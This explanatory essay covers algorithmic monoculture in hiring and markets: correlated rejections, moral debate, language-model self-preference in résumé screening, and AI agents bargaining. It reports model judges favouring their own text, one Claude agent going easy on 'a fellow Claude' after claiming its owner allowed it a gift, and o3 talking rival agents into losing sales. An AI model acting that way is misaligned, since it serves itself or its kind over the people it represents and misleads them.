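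Suppose two employers each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of people. H is the share of applicants actually rejected by both, divided by this 9%, so independent decisions give an H of 1. If the employers use identical algorithms on identical applications, they reject the same 30%, and H is 3.3. If 15% of applicants are rejected by both, H is about 1.7, and the correlation between the employers' decisions is 0.29.

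The ratio is hard to compare between markets because its maximum depends on how many applicants employers reject and how many employers there are. Two identical employers who each reject 90% of applicants have an H of only 1.1, since both would reject most people even if they decided independently. Ten identical employers who each reject 30% have an H of about 50,000. The share of applicants rejected by every employer, 90% in the first case and 30% in the second, is easier to interpret.

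Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used the measure to test whether systems built from common components fail the same people. On three algorithmic fairness datasets, training models on the same data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, and the increase was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. In their tests of RoBERTa for language and CLIP for images, both very old models by now, training only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged foundation model consistently led to more homogeneous outcomes than retraining the whole model for each task.

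A year later, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial systems that classified text, images and speech. They found that some people were misclassified by every available system. When a system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly, so the number of people misclassified by every system rarely fell.

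### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of real decisions. It covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The researchers could not see whom the employers hired, but they count applicants who were not recommended as rejected because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to look beyond the recommended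 ones.

Among people who applied for exactly four positions, 10% were rejected every time. The average position rejected 41.8% of applicants, so four independent decisions at that rate would all be rejections about 3% of the time. Among people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, whereas independent decisions would have produced almost no such cases. But only 522 people in the data applied for exactly ten positions, so that 4% is about 20 people, and the evidence is much stronger for smaller numbers of applications.

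Employers rarely shared the same model. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one employer, but very few applicants were screened by the same one at different employers. Most of the similarity in employers' decisions must come from elsewhere. One obvious source is the pymetrics games, because the company reused each applicant's results for 330 days, and one bad session could count against an applicant throughout that time. Employers with different models were still judging the same performance, much like the two firms in Ballestero and colleagues' example that read the same documents.

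In an earlier experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess in their own data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in ability, and independent employers would also tend to reject the same weak ones. Kline and his co-authors made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so employers had much less reason to reject the same people. The later study also had to treat different résumés as one person if they matched on name, age group and a few other characteristics. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality. Their data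 shows that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not how much of this would have happened with several unrelated vendors.

They also tested whether applying elsewhere would have helped. Because the models always give the same answer to the same input, pymetrics could run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people tend to apply for jobs like the ones they have already tried for, so the researchers also limited the choice to models that shared applicants with those that had already assessed the person. It then took 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Extra applications still helped, unlike in Peng and Garg's pure monoculture, but each helped much less than it would have if decisions were independent.

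The study also found racial disparities that pooled figures had hidden. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. This difference does not breach the US "four-fifths rule", under which regulators look for groups selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. However, 10.6% of individual positions did breach the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, published by Stanford HAI, goes further and states that such tools increase racial bias. The study cannot establish an increase, because it has no record of how the same employers would have hired without pymetrics.

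Employers who screen with language models may agree with each other either more or less than pymetrics's clients did. According to Ballestero and colleagues, Houser, Wang and Rao found in *Bias in AI and HR Recruiting Decisions* (2026) that language models evaluate résumés more similarly than human recruiters do. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models from different companies tend to depart from human résumé ratings in the same direction. Ballestero and colleagues also cite *When Colleges Compete* (2026), by Ali, Candelas and Shorrer, for theoretical results that generalise their hiring example.

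### The moral case against exclusion

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman gave the best-known moral argument against this kind of repeated rejection in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). An algorithm may reject people for arbitrary reasons, such as a pattern in its training data that is unrelated to the job. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is usually not a special moral wrong, because the applicant can go elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, the same arbitrary reason can shut a person out of a large part of the labour market. On this view, the scale of the exclusion makes it wrong, even if the victims do not share a race or sex.

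In a later manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss at length, Creel bases the objection on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which the test of a system is whether anyone could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom a shared algorithm excludes could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. She would prefer employers to randomise some of their screening decisions.

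Hedden and Raghavan think the objection fails. Raghavan also helped prove the 2021 theorem, so he accepts that monoculture can lead to worse hiring. Their main reply is that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs. If three people apply for two jobs, one of them will go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Rejection by one firm also doesn't imply rejection by the next, because the first firm's runner-up may be the next firm's top remaining candidate.

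This reply is strong for hiring as long as firms fill their vacancies, though Hedden and Raghavan note that firms chasing the same few candidates may fail to hire anyone. The reply is weaker where the number of places is not fixed. A bank can lend to everyone who meets its standard, so if a shared credit model misjudges someone, that person may go without a loan, and nobody else receives one in their place.

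The number of vacancies also does not determine who should miss out. In Ballestero and colleagues' example, half the applicants are left without jobs whether the agents read the same documents or different ones, but more of them are highly productive when the documents are the same. Those highly productive applicants have a complaint based on merit, but it is about the system's lower accuracy, so they would not have it against a shared algorithm that was more accurate than the independent ones together.

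Creel could answer that applicants deserve a chance as well as a fair result, and that an applicant has had no chance if an algorithm rejects them before a human sees the application. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. They argue that the applicant's chance came earlier, when they prepared the application. They concede that getting past the screen can help applicants, for example by giving them encouragement or interview practice, but think these benefits are usually small if someone else gets the job. Their argument limits what can be concluded from the pymetrics study, which counted recommendations, not jobs. Independent screening would probably have let more people past the first stage with at least one employer, but it would not have created more vacancies.

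A related objection is that monoculture makes each person's chance of a job either 0 or 1, while polyculture gives most people a chance in between. Hedden and Raghavan reply that fairness may require chances to match merit, and that intermediate chances can match it poorly. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

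Monoculture could also exclude a whole social group if the single algorithm is biased against it. Polyculture could do the same even if the 90 separate algorithms don't all share the bias, because people can miss out without coming last in anyone's ranking. Someone whom every firm ranks second gets nothing if each firm has a different first choice. Hedden and Raghavan show that if nothing is known about the algorithms, so that every ranking is equally likely, a group has the same chance of complete exclusion under both systems. Monoculture is worse if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, but polyculture can be worse if none is that biased.

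They add that bias is easier to find and correct when a single algorithm determines the results. The pymetrics study gives this some support, since one vendor held the records of 156 employers. But the researchers needed the vendor's permission to see the data, and the disparities appeared only when they examined each position separately.

The exclusion objection is perhaps most serious if the same people miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes this more likely. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so B is left out. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is left out again. Under monoculture, both firms use the same ranking, so a change in who comes last always changes who is left out. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent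 work. That is a reasonable standard, but pymetrics fell short of it by reusing game results for 330 days.

### Agency and gaming

Monoculture might also leave people with less control over their prospects. Someone rejected by one firm can normally learn from it and do better at the next, but a score that follows them everywhere makes this impossible. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the problem is a score that never changes, and that a shared algorithm could reward new skills. They also point out that some of the control people have under polyculture comes from money. Some students, for example, can afford 15 college applications.

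Monoculture can affect people differently, as the example of college entrance exams shows. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT and the other half accept only the ACT, a rival US test. A student who has time to prepare for both can compete in two separate pools, while others have to choose. If every college instead follows the same rule and accepts either test, students who can prepare for only one gain more control, because they can take the test that suits them and apply anywhere, but those who would have prepared for both lose some control along with their advantage.

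The opposite worry is that applicants will game a single algorithm. Learning a trick that raises one algorithm's score is more worthwhile if every employer uses that algorithm, whereas real improvement raises an applicant's score with any competent judge. Hedden and Raghavan note, however, that an applicant facing many algorithms could still pick one firm and learn to game its algorithm. They suggest combining many algorithms into one that averages their scores, so that a trick that works on only one of them barely raises the average. With language models, the trick may be as simple as having the employer's model write the application, because models tend to rate their own writing highly.

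Averaging would also address the loss of information that Kleinberg and Raghavan identified. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent scores hired the best people. Firms that each used their own score came close behind, and firms that shared a single unaveraged score did worst. This matches the result in Ballestero and colleagues' example when both firms read both documents. But someone has to pay for all the separate assessments, and a vendor may not find it worthwhile to collect information that adds only a little accuracy.

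Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more persuasive than any of these. If a shared system learns only from the people it selects, it can stop learning about everyone else. They simulated people repeatedly choosing between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one that had done better so far. When everyone saw the same history, an unlucky start could lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups with their own histories were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify it. In hiring, an applicant whom a shared system underrates may never get a job, so the system may never get the data that would correct its mistake. This revives part of Creel and Hellman's concern, because the same people could miss out for years even though the number of jobs has not changed.

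## Applicants and employers who use the same language model

Many applicants now use language models to write the résumés and cover letters that employers' models assess. If both sides use the same model, it assesses its own writing. If that model shows self-preference, a tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere, applicants who used it would gain an advantage unrelated to how well they could do the job.

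### The résumé experiment

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for self-preference with 2,245 real résumés from 24 occupations. The résumés, from the résumé-building site LiveCareer, predate the widespread use of language models. The researchers removed the summary from each résumé and had nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, write a new one of 30 to 80 words from what remained. Each model then acted as the employer's screener and chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human-written one, presented in random order. The prompt included neither the rest of the résumé nor a job description.

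Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the probability that a judge picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other summary. A score of 82% means the judge chose its own summary 91% of the time. Before adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human ones, with scores from 26% to 98%.

A model could get a high score by writing better than the applicants, so the researchers used a regression to adjust for features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The larger models still scored between 67% and 82%. Mistral 7B scored 28%, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed no preference. The researchers also recruited 18 people to compare 30 pairs of summaries each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the people thought the human-written one was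 better.

The main design also gave the models an advantage in content. In one example, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude and a knack for solving problems, while several of the models' versions add a degree, a second language and awards or high ratings for customer service. A judge that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer those with more facts. In a second test, the models therefore polished the human summary, with instructions not to add or remove anything. The regression results imply that self-preference fell from 82% to 49% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 69% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72% to 64% for DeepSeek-V3. Extra facts may explain much of GPT-4o's original score, but a large preference remains for all three models.

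### Matching the employer's model

A model that prefers its own summaries to human ones may favour machine-written prose in general. The evidence for self-preference is much weaker when a model's summaries are compared with another model's, which is the comparison needed to tell whether applicants gain by using the employer's model rather than another. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5% over Llama's and 12% over GPT-4o's, but Llama showed almost no preference for its own, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's. When human judgments were the standard of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant self-preference, although these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

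Even DeepSeek's preference for its own text over GPT-4o's may reflect the quality of the writing rather than self-preference, because GPT-4o shared it. Before adjustment, DeepSeek favoured its own summaries by 28%, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's by 39%. In the polishing test, Llama preferred its own versions to GPT-4o's by about 33%, and GPT-4o also preferred Llama's, by about 25%. An applicant evaluated by GPT-4o would therefore have done better using DeepSeek or Llama than using GPT-4o.

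### Shortlists and remedies

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting. In each run, five candidates from one occupation appeared twice, once with the summary they had written and once with the judge's version, and the judge picked four of the ten entries for interview. They ran this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. A judge with no preference would pick two entries of each kind on average. The entries with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in areas such as agriculture and the automotive trade.

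If the 60% is a relative increase in probability, the judge's own summaries filled about 2.5 of the four places. But Xu and colleagues elsewhere use "more likely" for a difference between two probabilities, in which case those summaries filled 3.5. Either way, the comparison is with people who used no model, so the figure doesn't measure what an applicant would gain by switching from one model to another.

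The researchers tried two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to consider only its quality. The other was a majority vote between the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Self-preference against human-written summaries, adjusted for quality, changed as follows:

| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
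| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote looks like the better remedy, but it may work partly by adding noise. If the two small models chose at random, they would disagree half the time, and the large model's vote would matter only then. The panel would show half the large model's self-preference, but also half its preference for good résumés over bad ones. The researchers report how much bias the vote removed, but not whether the panel could still identify strong candidates.

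### Why a model might prefer its own text

A model might favour its own writing because it recognises the text as its own, because it rates familiar text more highly or because the writing is better. Most of the evidence on these explanations comes from tasks other than hiring, such as marking answers to medical or coding questions.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between self-recognition and self-preference in cases where self-preference was harmful. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, since a model might claim a text as its own because it rates it highly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides better evidence that beliefs about authorship matter, because labels naming the author changed judges' scores for identical texts. Résumés don't normally carry such labels, but their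 absence may not reduce self-preference much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, self-preference was about as strong when judges weren't told which model had written each answer as when they were.

Researchers measure a text's familiarity to a model by its perplexity, which is low when the model can predict the text easily. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, it should disappear among texts that a judge can predict equally well. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the most predictable quarter of texts for each judge, using a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own work. The ratio was 1.48 for coding problems but only 1.03 for health questions, so familiarity can't fully explain the coding result, though it might explain the health result.

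Real differences in quality are a problem for every such study, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons don't separate them from bias. One solution is to compare how the model that wrote an answer ranks it with how other judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, so quality didn't fully explain the rankings.

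### Newer models and complete applications

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on cover letters. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, based on the CV alone, the letter alone or both.

Self-preference was small once the judges could see the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the most, scoring applications with its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. The figure for GPT-5-mini was 0.19 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference. By comparison, well-matched and moderately matched candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone. Roughly half of DeepSeek V4 Flash's and GPT-5-mini's preference for their own letters was shared by the nine judges as a group, who on average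 scored applications with DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters 0.10 points above the norm and those with GPT-5-mini's 0.12 points above it.

Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters written by one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters written by another. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates had letters from Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and the weaker ones had letters from DeepSeek V3.2. When everyone used the same model, about two of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25. The mismatch pushed out another 1.8 on average. This happened mostly because all the judges rated Llama's letters poorly, so the result is weak evidence about self-preference.

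All nine judges gave higher scores to letters that closely matched the job advertisement, and they also tended to score readable prose higher. Measurable features like these explained almost exactly as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did. A judge may therefore favour its own letters without recognising them, because it writes in the style it scores highly.

These experiments paired real CVs with jobs the candidates had never applied for, and no human recruiter checked the rankings. There seems to be no field evidence on self-preference itself, but Pagan and colleagues cite two studies of related effects in real markets. Wiles and Horton found that giving both employers and job seekers generative AI increased the number of applications without making matching more efficient. Galdin and Silbert found that on Freelancer.com, AI-written applications became so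 uninformative that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often.

### The same preference in product markets

Sellers could gain from a buyer's model in the same way. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of two offers for the same product. One offer used an online shop's description. The other used an advertisement that a model wrote from the product's title and a list of features GPT-4 had extracted from the shop's description. The experiment used 109 products and five models, each of which wrote advertisements and made recommendations. The researchers ran similar tests with abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films.

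Some models tended to pick whichever option came first, so each pair appeared in both orders. Even then, this tendency can hide much of a preference for model-written text. If a judge picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and the model-written one in 90% of the remaining cases, its measured preference for model-written text is only 58%.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the model-written text:

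| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The product result is the strongest evidence of bias because models and people preferred opposite descriptions. If the models had detected real signs of a better product, people should have noticed some of them. The evidence is weaker for papers and films, where people often liked the model-written text too. The film summaries may also have differed in substance, since the models wrote them from only the title and year. All the gaps are uncertain because there were so few human judges, and the models are now very old.

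Most of this preference was for model-written text in general. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions over human ones 88% of the time. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones 89% of the time, and Mixtral 8x22B did so 95% of the time. A seller would have gained from using GPT-4 whichever of these models the buyer used. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models from different companies make similar errors. People who write for themselves may therefore not be protected when the two sides use different providers.

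### The pressure to adopt a model

Laurito and colleagues call the cost of getting past such biased judges a "gate tax". People who can't or won't pay for a good model lose opportunities, and those who pay may get only protection from the bias.

Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for four interviews, and an applicant who uses the judge's favourite model is 60% more likely to be chosen than one who doesn't. If nobody uses it, each applicant has a 40% chance. The first to adopt it has a 60% chance, and the last applicant not using it has a 26% chance. Once everyone uses it, each applicant's chance returns to 40%. Each applicant therefore has a reason to adopt the model, even though the group gains nothing when all of them do.

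If judges favour their own text, applicants should guess which model the employer uses, and the safest guess is the market leader. Based on Menlo Ventures' 2026 shares of business spending, an applicant who always chose Anthropic would be right about 55% of the time. If judges instead share the same preferences, applicants should all use the model whose writing judges like best. Both cases push applicants and sellers towards one provider. However, Pagan and colleagues found small differences between leading models, which suggests that this pressure is currently much weaker than the pressure to use a model at all.

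Employers can lose information as applicants adopt language models, even if no language model judges the applications. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, used three models to rewrite real résumés to suit job postings, then ranked the résumés by textual similarity to the posting. The competing résumés became more alike, and one round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences were not supported by the original résumés. Removing or replacing the unsupported material undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in fit, but more than a third of the original top five still lost their places.

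Employers may not notice any of this. Pagan and colleagues point out that an interview may expose a weak candidate with a well-written letter, but a strong candidate whom the screener rejects never gets an interview. Employers also can't usually see which model an applicant used. They can choose a less biased judge, but they need to test it on complete applications, because the results can differ from those for letters alone. The choice of writer affected Gemini 3.5 Flash's judgments more than any other judge's when it was given only the letters, and less than any other's when it was also given the CVs.

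## An office market in which every buyer and seller was Claude

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market in December 2025 in which 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude sell their unwanted belongings to one another. Most earlier research on bargaining between AI agents used imaginary goods, but these participants handed over the real objects afterwards.

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent. The agents traded in a Slack channel, where a program called on them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no set bargaining procedure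 and never consulted the participants once trading began.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and participants didn't learn which run it was until they had answered a survey about the results of all four.

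In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged about 4. That average could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but participants were also broadly satisfied on other measures, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

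### What the better model was worth

Anthropic assigned models at random in the mixed runs, so it could compare how the same people did with each. They completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. To compare prices, Anthropic used all 782 deals from the four runs and adjusted for which item was sold. An Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12 and the mean of about $20. In the most striking case, the same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus.

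However, the deals did not happen at random, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have been better at finding promising ones. If so, the estimates overstate how much better they haggled.

The gap in average prices is larger. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that the adjusted estimate attributes to the buyer's model, so much of it probably reflects different goods. Deals in the real run, which were all between Opus agents, averaged about $21.50, so average prices can evidently differ by a few dollars with no change of model.

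Participants showed little sign in the survey of noticing which model they had. They rated deals by Opus and Haiku agents as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With a group this small, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference.

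It still wouldn't be surprising if they hadn't noticed. The average participant made about five deals in the real run, so at these estimates a Haiku agent would have cost its owner roughly $14 over the week, not counting missed deals. These participants saw four sets of results side by side, whereas an ordinary user would see only one and have nothing to compare it with.

### One model with many owners

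The owners' bargaining instructions mattered less than the model did. Some participants asked for a tough negotiator, while another wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" by his colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. The agents did follow their instructions, though. When one participant asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept it up throughout.

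If this held generally, a shared model would make everyone bargain in much the same way, whatever they asked for. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Participants wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each deal divided a surplus of $4,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on how much their two agents won against other people's. A separate group of people haggled over the same car themselves.

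The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's. The owners' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents knew nothing about them. Moving to better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* calls the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives more figures from the experiment. By its account, all the agents ran on one model, their results had a variance 16.5% higher than the people's, and only about 14% of their deals split the surplus evenly, compared with about 35% between people. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers whose behaviour depends on how a client describes them, so it has an interest in the conclusion that instructions matter more than models.

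The two experiments may have produced different results because Imas and his co-authors asked more of the owners. They paid people to write a full strategy and let them practise, while Anthropic's participants answered a few questions from Claude. Anthropic's analysis also sorted instructions only by whether they were aggressive, so better instructions might well have helped in ways it missed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also points to instructions as a central influence, based on a much larger competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that held 182,812 negotiations.

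Ballestero and colleagues cite the Camry experiment as finding no evidence that bargaining through AI makes outcomes more alike. They add that its buyers and sellers had conflicting interests, unlike the players in their own matching games. The finding is reassuring about one effect of monoculture but has little bearing on whether agents make the same mistakes about value, because everyone knew that the car was worth at least $18,000 to the seller and at most $22,000 to the buyer. In a real sale, a shared model could overvalue the car by $3,000 while prices still varied widely around the wrong figure.

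### A shared model as an equaliser

Project Deal can't show whether using Claude on both sides made prices better or worse. Anthropic varied the agents' capability but not their developer, and no run had the colleagues bargain for themselves. The participants were also volunteers who worked together and had no great need of the money. Companies bargaining with strangers would probably give their agents harsher instructions.

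The experiment does support one argument for sharing a model, which is that it gives both sides an equally good negotiator. Take an item that two Haiku agents would trade for $20. If the seller's and buyer's advantages simply add up, as Anthropic's analysis assumes, the price with each combination of models is:

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Opus sells | $22.68 | $20.23 |

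Each owner gains by using Opus, whatever the other side uses. But when both use it, the price ends up within 23 cents of where it started. An owner with the weaker model loses nothing by it if the other side uses the same model.

Equal capability is what matters here, and sharing a model is only one way to get it. Two Haiku agents are as evenly matched as two Opus agents, and models from rival companies might be too. Still, sharing a model prevents mismatches, which is useful because people who can't tell that their agent is outmatched have no reason to replace it.

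A mismatch can also do more damage than it did in Anthropic's office. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations in which five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek traded with one another and with copies of themselves. In a third of these, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would lose money for at least one side. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, it got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5% of such cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. It never got a copy of itself to do so. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 also mostly refused to sell to it at a loss, so a seller needed a capable model for protection, but not necessarily the same model as the buyer.

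Agents that share a model might also go easy on each other. In Project Deal, one agent said its owner had let it buy itself a gift, and offered $3 for a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent replied that it felt "cosmically correct" for them to go to "a fellow Claude". This is a single anecdote about a trivial sum, but an agent that favoured others running the same model, as some models favour their own writing, could cost its owner money.

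Some evidence suggests that related models find it easier to agree. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), three GPT and two Gemini models bargained over consumer goods under conditions such as a monopoly or a seller with a bad reputation. All the models except GPT-4o-mini generally closed deals more often with opponents from their own family, and both Gemini models did so in every type of market. One family being easier to deal with can't fully explain this, because then both families would have made more deals with it. Oh and colleagues suggest that similar design or training gives models compatible negotiating styles.

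Those models are now very old, and newer ones leave less room for such an effect. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from different companies, all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. More agreement is also a benefit only when both sides gain, and in some cases o3 talked its opponents into a loss.

### Copies that do not split evenly

A model may be better at buying than selling, or the reverse, so two copies of it may split the surplus unevenly. In Bergemann and colleagues' tests, the seller always named a price first. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly, with 48.5% going to the buyer. With two copies of o3, the best negotiator in both roles, the buyer got only 32.3%. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, so it gained much more from going first. A better shared model can therefore produce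 a less equal split. When buying from o3, a buyer still did better using o3 than using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got only 11.6%.

Liang and Xu found that this imbalance differs between companies. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In each one, a retailer and a supplier bargain over the quantity of goods and the total payment. Each unit costs the supplier 30 and sells in the shop for 60, and only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Both know how much each side loses by waiting another round, which Liang and Xu call its patience.

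When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. An even split isn't necessarily the right standard, because the buyer was less patient than the seller in two of the four settings and more patient in only one. All the models faced the same settings, however, so the differences between companies come from the models. The researchers could not identify the cause, but general agreeableness is an unlikely one because it should have pushed all the models in the same direction.

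The table shows the buyer's share for each pairing of the companies' leading models:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

A retailer facing a supplier that used GPT-5.2 would have done worst by choosing the same model. If both sides used Qwen3-Max, the retailer would have taken nearly everything. The split was closest to even when both used Gemini 3 Pro, though some pairings of different models came as close, such as a GPT-5.2 supplier with a Gemini retailer. Liang and Xu did not test Claude, so these results don't show which role, if either, it favours.

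Such a bias would have mattered less in Project Deal than in a supply chain. Anthropic's employees could both buy and sell, so a model that favoured buyers would have helped them in some deals and hurt them in others. A supermarket always buys from its suppliers, so a shared model that favours sellers would cost it money in every deal.

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, and the gains from matching the other side's model were again uneven. A seller using GPT-5-mini against GPT-5.2 gave up 52% of the surplus, compared with 38% when both sides used GPT-5.2. A buyer making the same upgrade would have raised their share only from 35% to 38%. A shared model can also be equally bad for both parties. When two copies of the much older GPT-4o-mini bargained, 36% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one party.

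Owners who share a model can still shift the outcome through their instructions. Across the nine models, the buyer's share rose from about 40% when the buyer was much less patient than the seller to 71% when it was much more patient. An owner can freely write any level of patience into an agent's instructions. But each agent in the experiment was told the other's patience as a fact, and a real opponent would have good reason to doubt it.

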